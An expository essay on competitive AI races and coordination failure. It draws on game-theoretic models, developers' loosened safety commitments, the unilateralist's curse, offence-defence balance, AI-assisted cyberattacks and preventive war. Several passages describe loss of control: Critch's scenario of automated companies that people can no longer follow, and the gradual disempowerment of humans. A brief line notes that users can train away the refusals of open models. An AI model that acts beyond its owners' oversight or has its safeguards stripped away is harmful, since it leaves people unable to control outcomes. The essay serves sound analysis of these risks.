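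Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, whereas real developers can watch one another and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the danger is moderate, there are two stable outcomes. Either both firms always race, or equally advanced firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing, but the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

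In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for rival firms to sustain a joint pause, because a firm that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still pausing. Openness is therefore useful when rivals can react by slowing down together, but dangerous when they can only react by cutting their precautions. Inspectors' reports that a rival has stopped would help more than rankings that show it is close behind.

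A last assumption, that safety is something a team gives up for speed, may not always hold, because customers may prefer a reliable product and some safety research makes a product more useful. But safety research takes time, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for it. The paper uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's distinction between how capable a developer's systems are and how capable a system the developer could handle safely. Developers can stay safe by limiting the capability of their systems or by learning to handle more capable ones. Racing makes it harder to limit capability and gives researchers less time to use each generation of AI to prepare for the next.

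### What competitors have done

The clearest evidence that competition weakens precautions comes from other industries. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011, after American Airlines turned to Airbus for a large order, it decided to put bigger engines on its old 737 instead. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators listed the pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss may not deter a company that underestimates the risk.

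Several AI developers have also weakened their safety commitments or been slow to meet them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published a safety report only weeks later, although it had promised governments such reports. Google said the release was experimental. In April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not add much to the overall risk, but the clause still lets one company's carelessness lower another's standards. In February 2026 Anthropic added conditions to its promise to stop training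 more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

Developers have also sometimes delayed or restricted releases over safety concerns. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests, because it could not recall the model once it was released. It released the model the next month. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, but gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems.

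Under the precipice model, the companies with the clearest leads should hold back most, and the Mythos decision may be an example. But Anthropic also had its reputation to protect and could still earn money from the organisations it admitted. None of these decisions shows what a company would have done without competitors. Kaplan's explanation is the most direct evidence because he named competition as a reason, though a company may be more comfortable giving that reason than others.

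For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. In each of three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the chance that such races would cause a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before, and at between 5 and 10 per cent with practical safeguards.

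These numbers measure the participants' beliefs, and people who volunteer for a long study of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. The definition of a catastrophe was also broad, covering a million deaths but also a $100 billion loss, which a much smaller accident could cause.

### The race as an excuse

People who want less regulation can also cite a race as a reason for it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians have argued that safety rules will let a foreign rival win. Supporters of the failed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws said that without it the United States would lose to China, and OpenAI told the government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

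Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security matters most, and asks whether sacrificing regulation would serve it. It would do so only if

1. a burst of extra speed produced a lasting lead;
2. regulation slowed developers down substantially; and
3. the lead added more to security than the missing safeguards took away.

Abiri answers the first claim by reporting that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. He answers the third by pointing out that dangerous abilities also spread to criminals and hostile states, and that good safeguards would hinder this spread.

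The first reply is a good answer to anyone who promises a permanent lead, but it does not make the race less dangerous, because in the precipice model small leads drive teams to give up precautions. A supporter of racing can also answer that a lead of a few months would be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. The second reply is weaker, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules, and findings about cleaner factories may tell us little about the delay from testing an AI model for months. Abiri has a stronger case in asking for evidence, because a company profits if people believe its claim that regulation will lose the race.

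The missile gap shows how wrong such a belief can be. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence officers predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force gave some of the highest figures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of falling behind. In September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

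The discovery did not end the arms race that fear of an imaginary missile gap had helped to start. The Kennedy administration went on to deploy a large missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union now faced a real gap, and Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to narrow it.

American and Chinese AI companies plainly compete today, and each country can use the other's models and judge their quality. Governments' intentions are much less clear. A Chinese company that wants customers and a Chinese government that wants to dominate the world with superintelligence would look much the same to officials in Washington for some time, but only the second would justify the risks of a race for domination.

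### A failure that nobody intends

Races in the models above end with a winner, and sometimes with a disaster. In a 2021 essay on what he called multipolar failure, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower process with no finishing line:

1. Companies use AI to automate management as well as labour, because faster decisions win business.
2. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and people can no longer follow what they do.
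3. Any company that slows down to let people check its decisions loses ground to one that does not.
4. The companies come to produce mainly what other automated companies need, and eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as clean water and farmland.

The outcome in this scenario does not require a machine to rebel or an executive to want it. Critch stressed that the process does not depend on any particular company. If one drops out, another takes its place, so making a single company's AI safe would not stop the process.

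Competition can shrink considerate companies' share of an economy even if none of them becomes less considerate. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies that spend some of their income on human needs beyond what their customers pay for, and that these companies grow by 3 per cent a year while the rest grow by 5 per cent. After 50 years the considerate companies make up about 28 per cent of the economy, and after 100 years about 13 per cent.

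Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from companies to governments and culture in a paper on gradual disempowerment. They think institutions have served people reasonably well partly because institutions needed them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. This generalises Madison's unstated premise that nobody can use power without the cooperation of many others. If AI can do the work, institutions have less reason to do what people want. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another, for instance when automated companies use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. People might keep the vote but have less and less influence through it.

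A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments have been unresponsive to their people. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it has used the money largely for its citizens. This suggests that institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for taxes. It doesn't show whether they would survive if the government hardly needed its citizens at all, because even the richest oil state needs its own people as soldiers and officials.

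Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that somebody owns the companies in Critch's story. If the owners' AI systems did what the owners wanted, the systems would warn them that the drinking water was running out, and the owners would not choose to die of thirst. On this view, the disaster in the story could happen only if the AI systems failed to serve their owners, which is a more familiar problem. Critch answers that each owner, like each fishing crew that sees the fish disappearing, may see the danger and still be unable to stop it alone.

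The objection narrows the claim. Owners who are rich enough could protect themselves for a long time, so a few people might at first have great power while many have little. People could also use their governments to tax automated companies or forbid them to take certain resources. But a government that held back its automated industries to protect its citizens would still have to worry about becoming weaker than its neighbours.

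## How one careless or hostile actor can defeat everyone's caution

A race tempts all its competitors to take risks, but one competitor may be enough to cause a disaster. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Their usual example is an island where each landowner maintains one stretch of the sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods, however high the others build. If any of several laboratories could release a dangerous virus, everyone's safety depends on the least careful one.

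### Counting actors instead of years

The formula for the risk of war over many years also works for many actors in a single year, with the number of actors replacing the number of years. If each actor has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent with five actors and about 64 per cent with 50.

Some actors are less careful than others. Suppose 49 laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident and a fiftieth has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one accident is about 24 per cent. If the 49 all halve their risk, it falls only to 22 per cent, but if the fiftieth halves its own, it falls to 14 per cent. A regulator should therefore look for the worst laboratory first, though it may well be in a country that admits no inspectors.

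The formula also assumes that the actors' risks are independent. If they are not, the true risk can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Laboratories that follow the same faulty manual will tend to fail together or not at all. If all 50 always failed together, the chance of any failure would be only 2 per cent, but a failure would involve all of them. The risk can be higher when one scientist decides against a dangerous experiment, because the credit for doing it first is still available and each refusal may make someone else more likely to go ahead. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, but for 50 actors at 2 per cent each, that sum is 100 per cent.

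### The unilateralist's curse

Harm can also come from people who are neither careless nor hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning members, any of whom can carry out a project that affects everybody. Each member judges separately whether the project would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic one decides for the whole group and has probably overestimated the benefits. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

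"The Unilateralist's Curse" models each actor's estimate of a project as its true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, and about two-thirds are smaller than one point. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of judging the project beneficial. The chance that at least one actor judges it beneficial and goes ahead is 58 per cent with five actors and 97 per cent with twenty. In one of the paper's imaginary cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and one does so although the other nineteen decide against it.

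For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The problem also occurs in reverse when any one member of a group can block a project. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five decides, and the council will tend to do too little. Anyone who divides control over a technology therefore has to choose between letting each power centre act alone, which allows too many harmful projects, and giving each a veto, which blocks too many useful ones.

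### Remedies, and the case for dissent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to follow it.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning. This may be impossible if the evidence is itself dangerous, and people who know the same facts can still disagree.

The second remedy, which needs no communication, is for each actor to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Under the model's assumptions, if there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above about 0.54. If there are four, the estimate should be above 1. A forum essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, stresses that actors who allow for the curse can largely avoid it, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such.

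The third is to defer to the group, even while privately disagreeing. People can follow existing laws, hold a vote or, if they cannot communicate, do what they think a majority would choose. The table applies the model to five actors.

| Rule | A harmful project (true value −1) goes ahead | A useful project (true value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
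| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One member, chosen arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |

Voting works best here, but someone has to decide who votes. If only those able to carry out the project take part, the vote excludes everyone else the project would affect, as well as people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was wrong. National laws don't settle the matter either, because the most permissive country then determines the outcome, as the most optimistic person would have without them.

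The main objection to deferring to the group is that it would silence valuable dissent. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Most officials with access would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that dissenters who turned out to be right may be easier to remember than those who did harm, and that a vote could include outsiders. They accept that scholars were once so deferential that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good than harm. But today's scientists win prizes for being first, so they probably need less encouragement to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum essay, defends unilateral action more broadly.

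The model supports Ellsberg's decision to leak if the insiders share a bias. Suppose a leak would do one point of good, but five officials whose department it would embarrass each undervalue it by two points on average. The leak would happen only 3 per cent of the time if a majority had to approve it, but 58 per cent of the time if any one official could act alone. The case for deferring to the group is therefore strongest when its members have different interests and a mistake would be irreversible.

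### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Supporters of publication said the findings would help health officials watch for a pandemic. Critics feared that someone might misuse the findings or that other laboratories would have accidents while repeating the work.

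In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, though it had no power to order this. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

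Neither team published against the wishes of the others, so this was not an example of the unilateralist's curse. The participants shared evidence, paused and voted, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But they began only after both teams had finished the experiments and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The choice of voters also seems to have mattered, since a panel of flu specialists was less worried than the biosecurity board had been at first.

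The US government then began reviewing risky experiments before paying for them, and from 2014 to 2017 it suspended funding for some kinds. Like the earlier rules on recombinant DNA, these measures applied mainly to government-funded work.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Many laboratories had the necessary skills and held back. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none alerted the public.

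Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had avoided supervision and that his team had forged an ethical review. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and Chinese authorities confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Scientists from several countries called for a worldwide moratorium, and the World Health Organization set up a committee that recommended international standards and a way to report suspect research.

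He Jiankui's case resembles the unilateralist's curse, because nearly everyone able to do the experiment judged it wrong and one person did it. But the court found that he had sought fame and profit, whereas the curse describes people who are trying to serve the common good. His secrecy also suggests he knew that his colleagues would have voted against the experiment. Voluntary restraint works on people who want their colleagues' approval before they act, as the flu researchers did. Stopping someone who expects to win approval afterwards depends on colleagues being willing to report what they know.

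Institutions could respond afterwards because the immediate harm from He Jiankui's experiment was limited to three children, whose future health nobody can predict. They would have had much less chance to do so if he had released a contagious virus.

### Whether attack or defence is easier

The harm the worst actor can do depends partly on how well everyone else can protect themselves. The offence-defence balance is the ease and cost of attacking with a technology relative to defending against it. Jervis used the idea in 1978 to explain why the security dilemma is worse at some times than others. In his terms, the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

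Jervis divided the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state needs more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Suppose it needs 50 cents, but each side fears that the other's new forces could also attack. If A adds $100 million of forces, B adds $50 million, A adds $25 million and so on, until A has spent about $133 million and B about $67 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, each response is larger than the one before, and the race has no natural end. The second question is whether it is better to strike first with the forces one has. If it is, a crisis is more likely to become a war, as with the two vulnerable nuclear arsenals described earlier.

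The offence-defence balance is hard to measure. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answer critics by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Governments can still misjudge it. In 1914 many European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but machine guns and barbed wire had made defence much stronger. A greater advantage for the offence is not always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states do worst when the offence has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars.

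### Why more investment can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If a program contains N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, independently of each other, the attacker can expect to have

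A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. The table shows what happens when a program has 100 flaws and both sides improve equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, better tools mainly help the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, and eventually the attacker has none left to exploit. Invasions can follow the same pattern. A small army cannot guard a whole border, so the attacker concentrates on a gap, but when both armies are very large, the defender can cover the whole border.

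When an attacker and a defender both expand their forces, the expansion will help the attacker at first and the defender later if the attacker can initially find gaps but the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and wins wherever it does so. This pattern may also appear under other conditions. Missile defence probably does not follow it, because interceptors miss, and they would get in one another's way if the defender fired enough of them to cover every path. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. Four missiles get through out of 100, and 40 out of 1,000, so expanding both forces at this ratio always helps the attacker.

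The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. It also assumes that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as they find it. If both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender repairs only 60 in time, the attacker has about 36 to use instead of nine. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender even at an early stage.

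### Building defences first

If the balance can change, people can try to change it deliberately. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in November 2023 under the name d/acc. P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes it as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, says the name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they endanger, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws.

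Defence is attractive because it does not require anyone to identify the worst actor. Suppose again that 50 actors each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A defence that stops nine out of ten would-be disasters, whether attacks or accidents, lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 64 per cent to just under 10 per cent. Reducing the number of actors from 50 to five would lower the risk by about as much, but someone would have to decide which five to trust.

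One difficulty is that many defensive tools can also help an attacker. A program that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers will also find them for a thief. Another is funding defences that benefit everyone. Clean air in a station protects every passenger, but no single passenger will pay for it. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* expresses doubt that a shared culture of building defensive technology would last if people's incentives pushed the other way. Governments could improve the incentives by buying such technology, as they already buy vaccines.

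The most serious problem is that societies may not have time to respond. Societies have often solved the problems that technology caused, such as smog, but usually after years of damage. That approach fails if the first disaster is overwhelming, or if an invention is so destructive and easy to make that no defence can keep up. Besides defence, Buterin considers legal liability for harm and, as a stronger measure, the ability to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two.

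### Open-weight models and the attacks of autumn 2026

Open-weight AI models can bring the two aims of d/acc, defence and decentralisation, into conflict. Anyone can run such a model, so no company or government can easily cut off its users, as the American government cut off users of Anthropic's best models for twenty days. A hospital can use one to check its software without sending confidential files to anyone, and independent researchers can study how it works. But the developer can't recall it or see who is misusing it, and skilled users can train away its refusals. A single optimist can also make the decision to release one for everyone. If ten developers have equally capable models and nine keep theirs private, the tenth can still give the world that capability.

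Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. In September 2026 one of its senior officials, David Chismon, said that attackers would benefit more for now. Martin (2026) reports his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Attackers can see at once whether their program has broken in, and they lose little if it fails. A defender's program works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step.

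Both sides were already finding more flaws. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

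On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), was about automated hacking tools, many of which people had built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to these tools, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster and more persistent than people could manage, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys. The NCSC said that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

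The NCSC's findings partly support both sides of the debate over open-weight models. These models made attacks cheaper, as critics had warned. But keeping every model private would not have stopped attackers who bought stolen access, and the attacks needed no secret knowledge. Nobody has measured how many of the attacks would have happened without open models.

The findings also fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that attackers benefit first, though for a slightly different reason. Their model covers flaws the defender has not found, whereas many of these victims had failed to correct weaknesses that security experts had understood for years. Better tools for finding flaws won't protect an organisation that does not act on the results. If 95 per cent of 10,000 organisations follow the official advice, an automated attacker can still search for the other 500 with little effort.

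The official reassurance also covers only the attacks that the NCSC has seen. The current tools are easy to detect, but the agency warns that later ones may not be. On 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet. The models solved a test rather than carrying out a real attack, but the result shows what attackers may be able to do once models this capable are widely available.

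Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before anyone releases an equally capable open one. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. If an open model catches up six months later, those organisations will have had six months to find and repair their flaws. Everyone else is still exposed, including small companies and poorer countries that were not selected.

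## Sudden shifts in power and preventive attack

A head start that gives defenders time to repair their software can frighten a rival government, which may wonder what else the leading side will do with it. A balance of power can therefore fail while it is still even, because one side expects it to change. If state B can see that state A will soon have a missile B cannot match, B's best time to fight is before A finishes building the missile. An attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger is called preventive, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to strike first when the rival seems about to attack.

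### Why a better bargain fails

War destroys things, so there is nearly always some way to divide the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever fail to agree on such a division. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later gain the power and motive to break it.

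Suppose a declining state and a rising one have to divide a benefit worth 100 points in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the whole benefit in both periods, and each side loses 15 points from the fighting. The declining state has a 0.8 probability of winning that war, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145 points.

If there is peace, the rising state can offer the declining state at most all 100 points in the first period. In the second period, the rising state is stronger and sets the terms, so it only has to give the declining state what that state could get by fighting. The table shows the result for two values of the declining state's later chance of winning.

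| Later chance of winning | War now | Peace, first period | Peace, second period | Peace, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 145 | up to 100 | 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 | up to 115 |
| 0.65 | 145 | up to 100 | 0.65 × 100 − 15 = 50 | up to 150 |

The declining state attacks if its chance of winning a later war is below 0.6, so it attacks at 0.3, but at 0.65 it can do better by keeping the peace.

The war in the first row leaves the rising state with 0.2 × 200 − 15 = 25 points, so the two states share 170 points instead of 200. If the rising state gave up 100 points now and 50 later, the declining state would have 150 and the rising state 50, and both would be better off. The rising state would gladly promise this, but once it was strong it could give up only 15 instead of 50, and under anarchy nobody could enforce the promise.

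Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general test. War follows if the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than peace would save. In the first row that amount grows by 30 points (from 25 to 55) and peace also saves 30, so the outcome depends on who sets the later terms. If the declining state could set them, it would keep 45 points in the second period, and peace would be worth 145 to it, the same as war. Fearon assumes that the rising state sets them, which makes war the better choice for the declining state. If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.2, it would attack whoever set the terms.

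Preventive attack differs from the security dilemma because it can happen even when neither state is unsure of the other's motives. Fearon points out that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone knew it would have less reason to keep the promise as its army grew. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

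Small concessions can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it thought he would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The example above assumes that a war settles both periods. If the war settled only the first, an attack would be worth 80 − 15 + 15 = 80 points, less than the 115 available from peace. A preventive attack therefore makes sense only if it stops the rival's rise for good, or at least for a long time.

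### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end, so the United States was in the position of the declining state.

People disagreed about how long the United States would be the only country with the atomic bomb. General Groves, who directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one and that the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war if the Soviet Union rejected international control of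 atomic energy.

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a secret memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive nuclear war. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the government to redefine aggression, because "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed these passages to draw President Truman's attention and told him the decision was political. Truman, who later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," never adopted the policy.

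The best-known calls for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, after the American atomic monopoly had ended. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke of starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, recommended an attack in an interview. The air force removed Anderson from his post. Time's *Background For War* found that Americans kept talking about preventive war after Truman had silenced his officials.

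The United States did not attack, partly because of Truman's principles and partly because the military prospects were poor. The country had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* explains that the first plan for a war with the Soviet Union relied on forward air bases that were not yet available. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. According to the report, the attacks were unlikely to break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

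These estimates change the example a great deal. If the declining state lost 70 points in a war instead of 15, attacking would be worth only 90, and it would do better to accept the 100 points offered now, even if it got nothing later. Groves's forecast also mattered, since a leader who expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to attack this year. Groves was wrong by sixteen years, partly because Soviet spies had copied American designs.

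The monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than Byrnes had hoped. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control and blockaded Berlin. A threat to bomb Moscow over the government of Bulgaria would have been hard to believe, especially so soon after the two countries had been allies. Stalin had also ordered his scientists to build a bomb quickly, and it suited him to seem unimpressed until they succeeded. The monopoly may still have had some effect. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war in 1948.

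### Osirak

In a preventive attack on 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs and that Israel would not let an enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

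Defenders of the strike argue that the reactor could have given Iraq plutonium, and that without the attack Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to produce plutonium there in secret. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that before the attack Iraq's nuclear work had lacked direction and the country had no organised weapons programme. Afterwards Saddam set up the secret programme that inspectors later missed, and gave it far more staff and money. It relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder for Iraq but easier to hide.

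Both sides could be partly right. Suppose that without the strike there was a 40 per cent chance that Saddam would commit himself fully to a bomb, and a 50 per cent chance of success by 1991 if he did, making the overall chance 20 per cent. If the strike made his commitment certain but cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, the overall chance stayed the same. Nobody can check these numbers, because they depend on what Saddam would have decided if the reactor had survived. But the evidence that he expanded the programme after 1981 is fairly strong, and it fits Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection. The attack destroyed the reactor without settling whether Iraq would get a bomb later, and it left Israel less able to see what Iraq was doing.

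### What would let one power pull away

The most dangerous shift would give one actor a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others combined. A monopoly on a new weapon may not be enough, as the United States found when it alone had nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

If a rival needs two years to copy a weapon, a leader who can build and deploy it in six months has eighteen months in which to use it. Secrecy also helps the leader, because rivals who do not know about the weapon will neither copy it nor attack to stop it. But a rival that wrongly suspects a secret project may attack anyway.

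The third is a technology whose gains compound, so that each advance makes the next one easier. A small lead can then widen quickly, because the growth rate itself rises with capability. Under ordinary exponential growth, if A starts 10 per cent ahead of B and both double their capability every year, A stays 10 per cent ahead. Suppose instead that B starts with a capability of 1 and grows at 10 per cent a year, A starts with 1.1 and grows at 11 per cent, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. After eight years A has about 9 and B has 5. After nine years A has 110 and B has 10. No real technology can grow like this for long, but one might do so for long enough to shift the balance of power.

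### One dominant AI power or several

People who expect advanced AI to produce one dominant power usually rely on this kind of compounding, since AI can help design better AI. There is some evidence that it does. In May 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent by speeding up a calculation used in the process. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic estimated on average that Claude made them about 50 per cent more productive. Models have improved greatly since then, so the effect is probably larger now.

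Faster research will widen a lead only if nothing else holds the work back. If AI does half of the research ten times as fast, but the other half consists of waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. The leader must also have a better AI assistant than its rivals, because if every laboratory can use similar models, all of them speed up together.

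Leads in AI have been short so far. Cotra put the leading companies within a few months of one another, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Followers can catch up by hiring a leader's staff, reading published research or training on its models' answers. But comparing public models may understate a lead, because a company can keep its best model to itself for months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra also argued that a lead of a few months would matter more if AI greatly sped up research.

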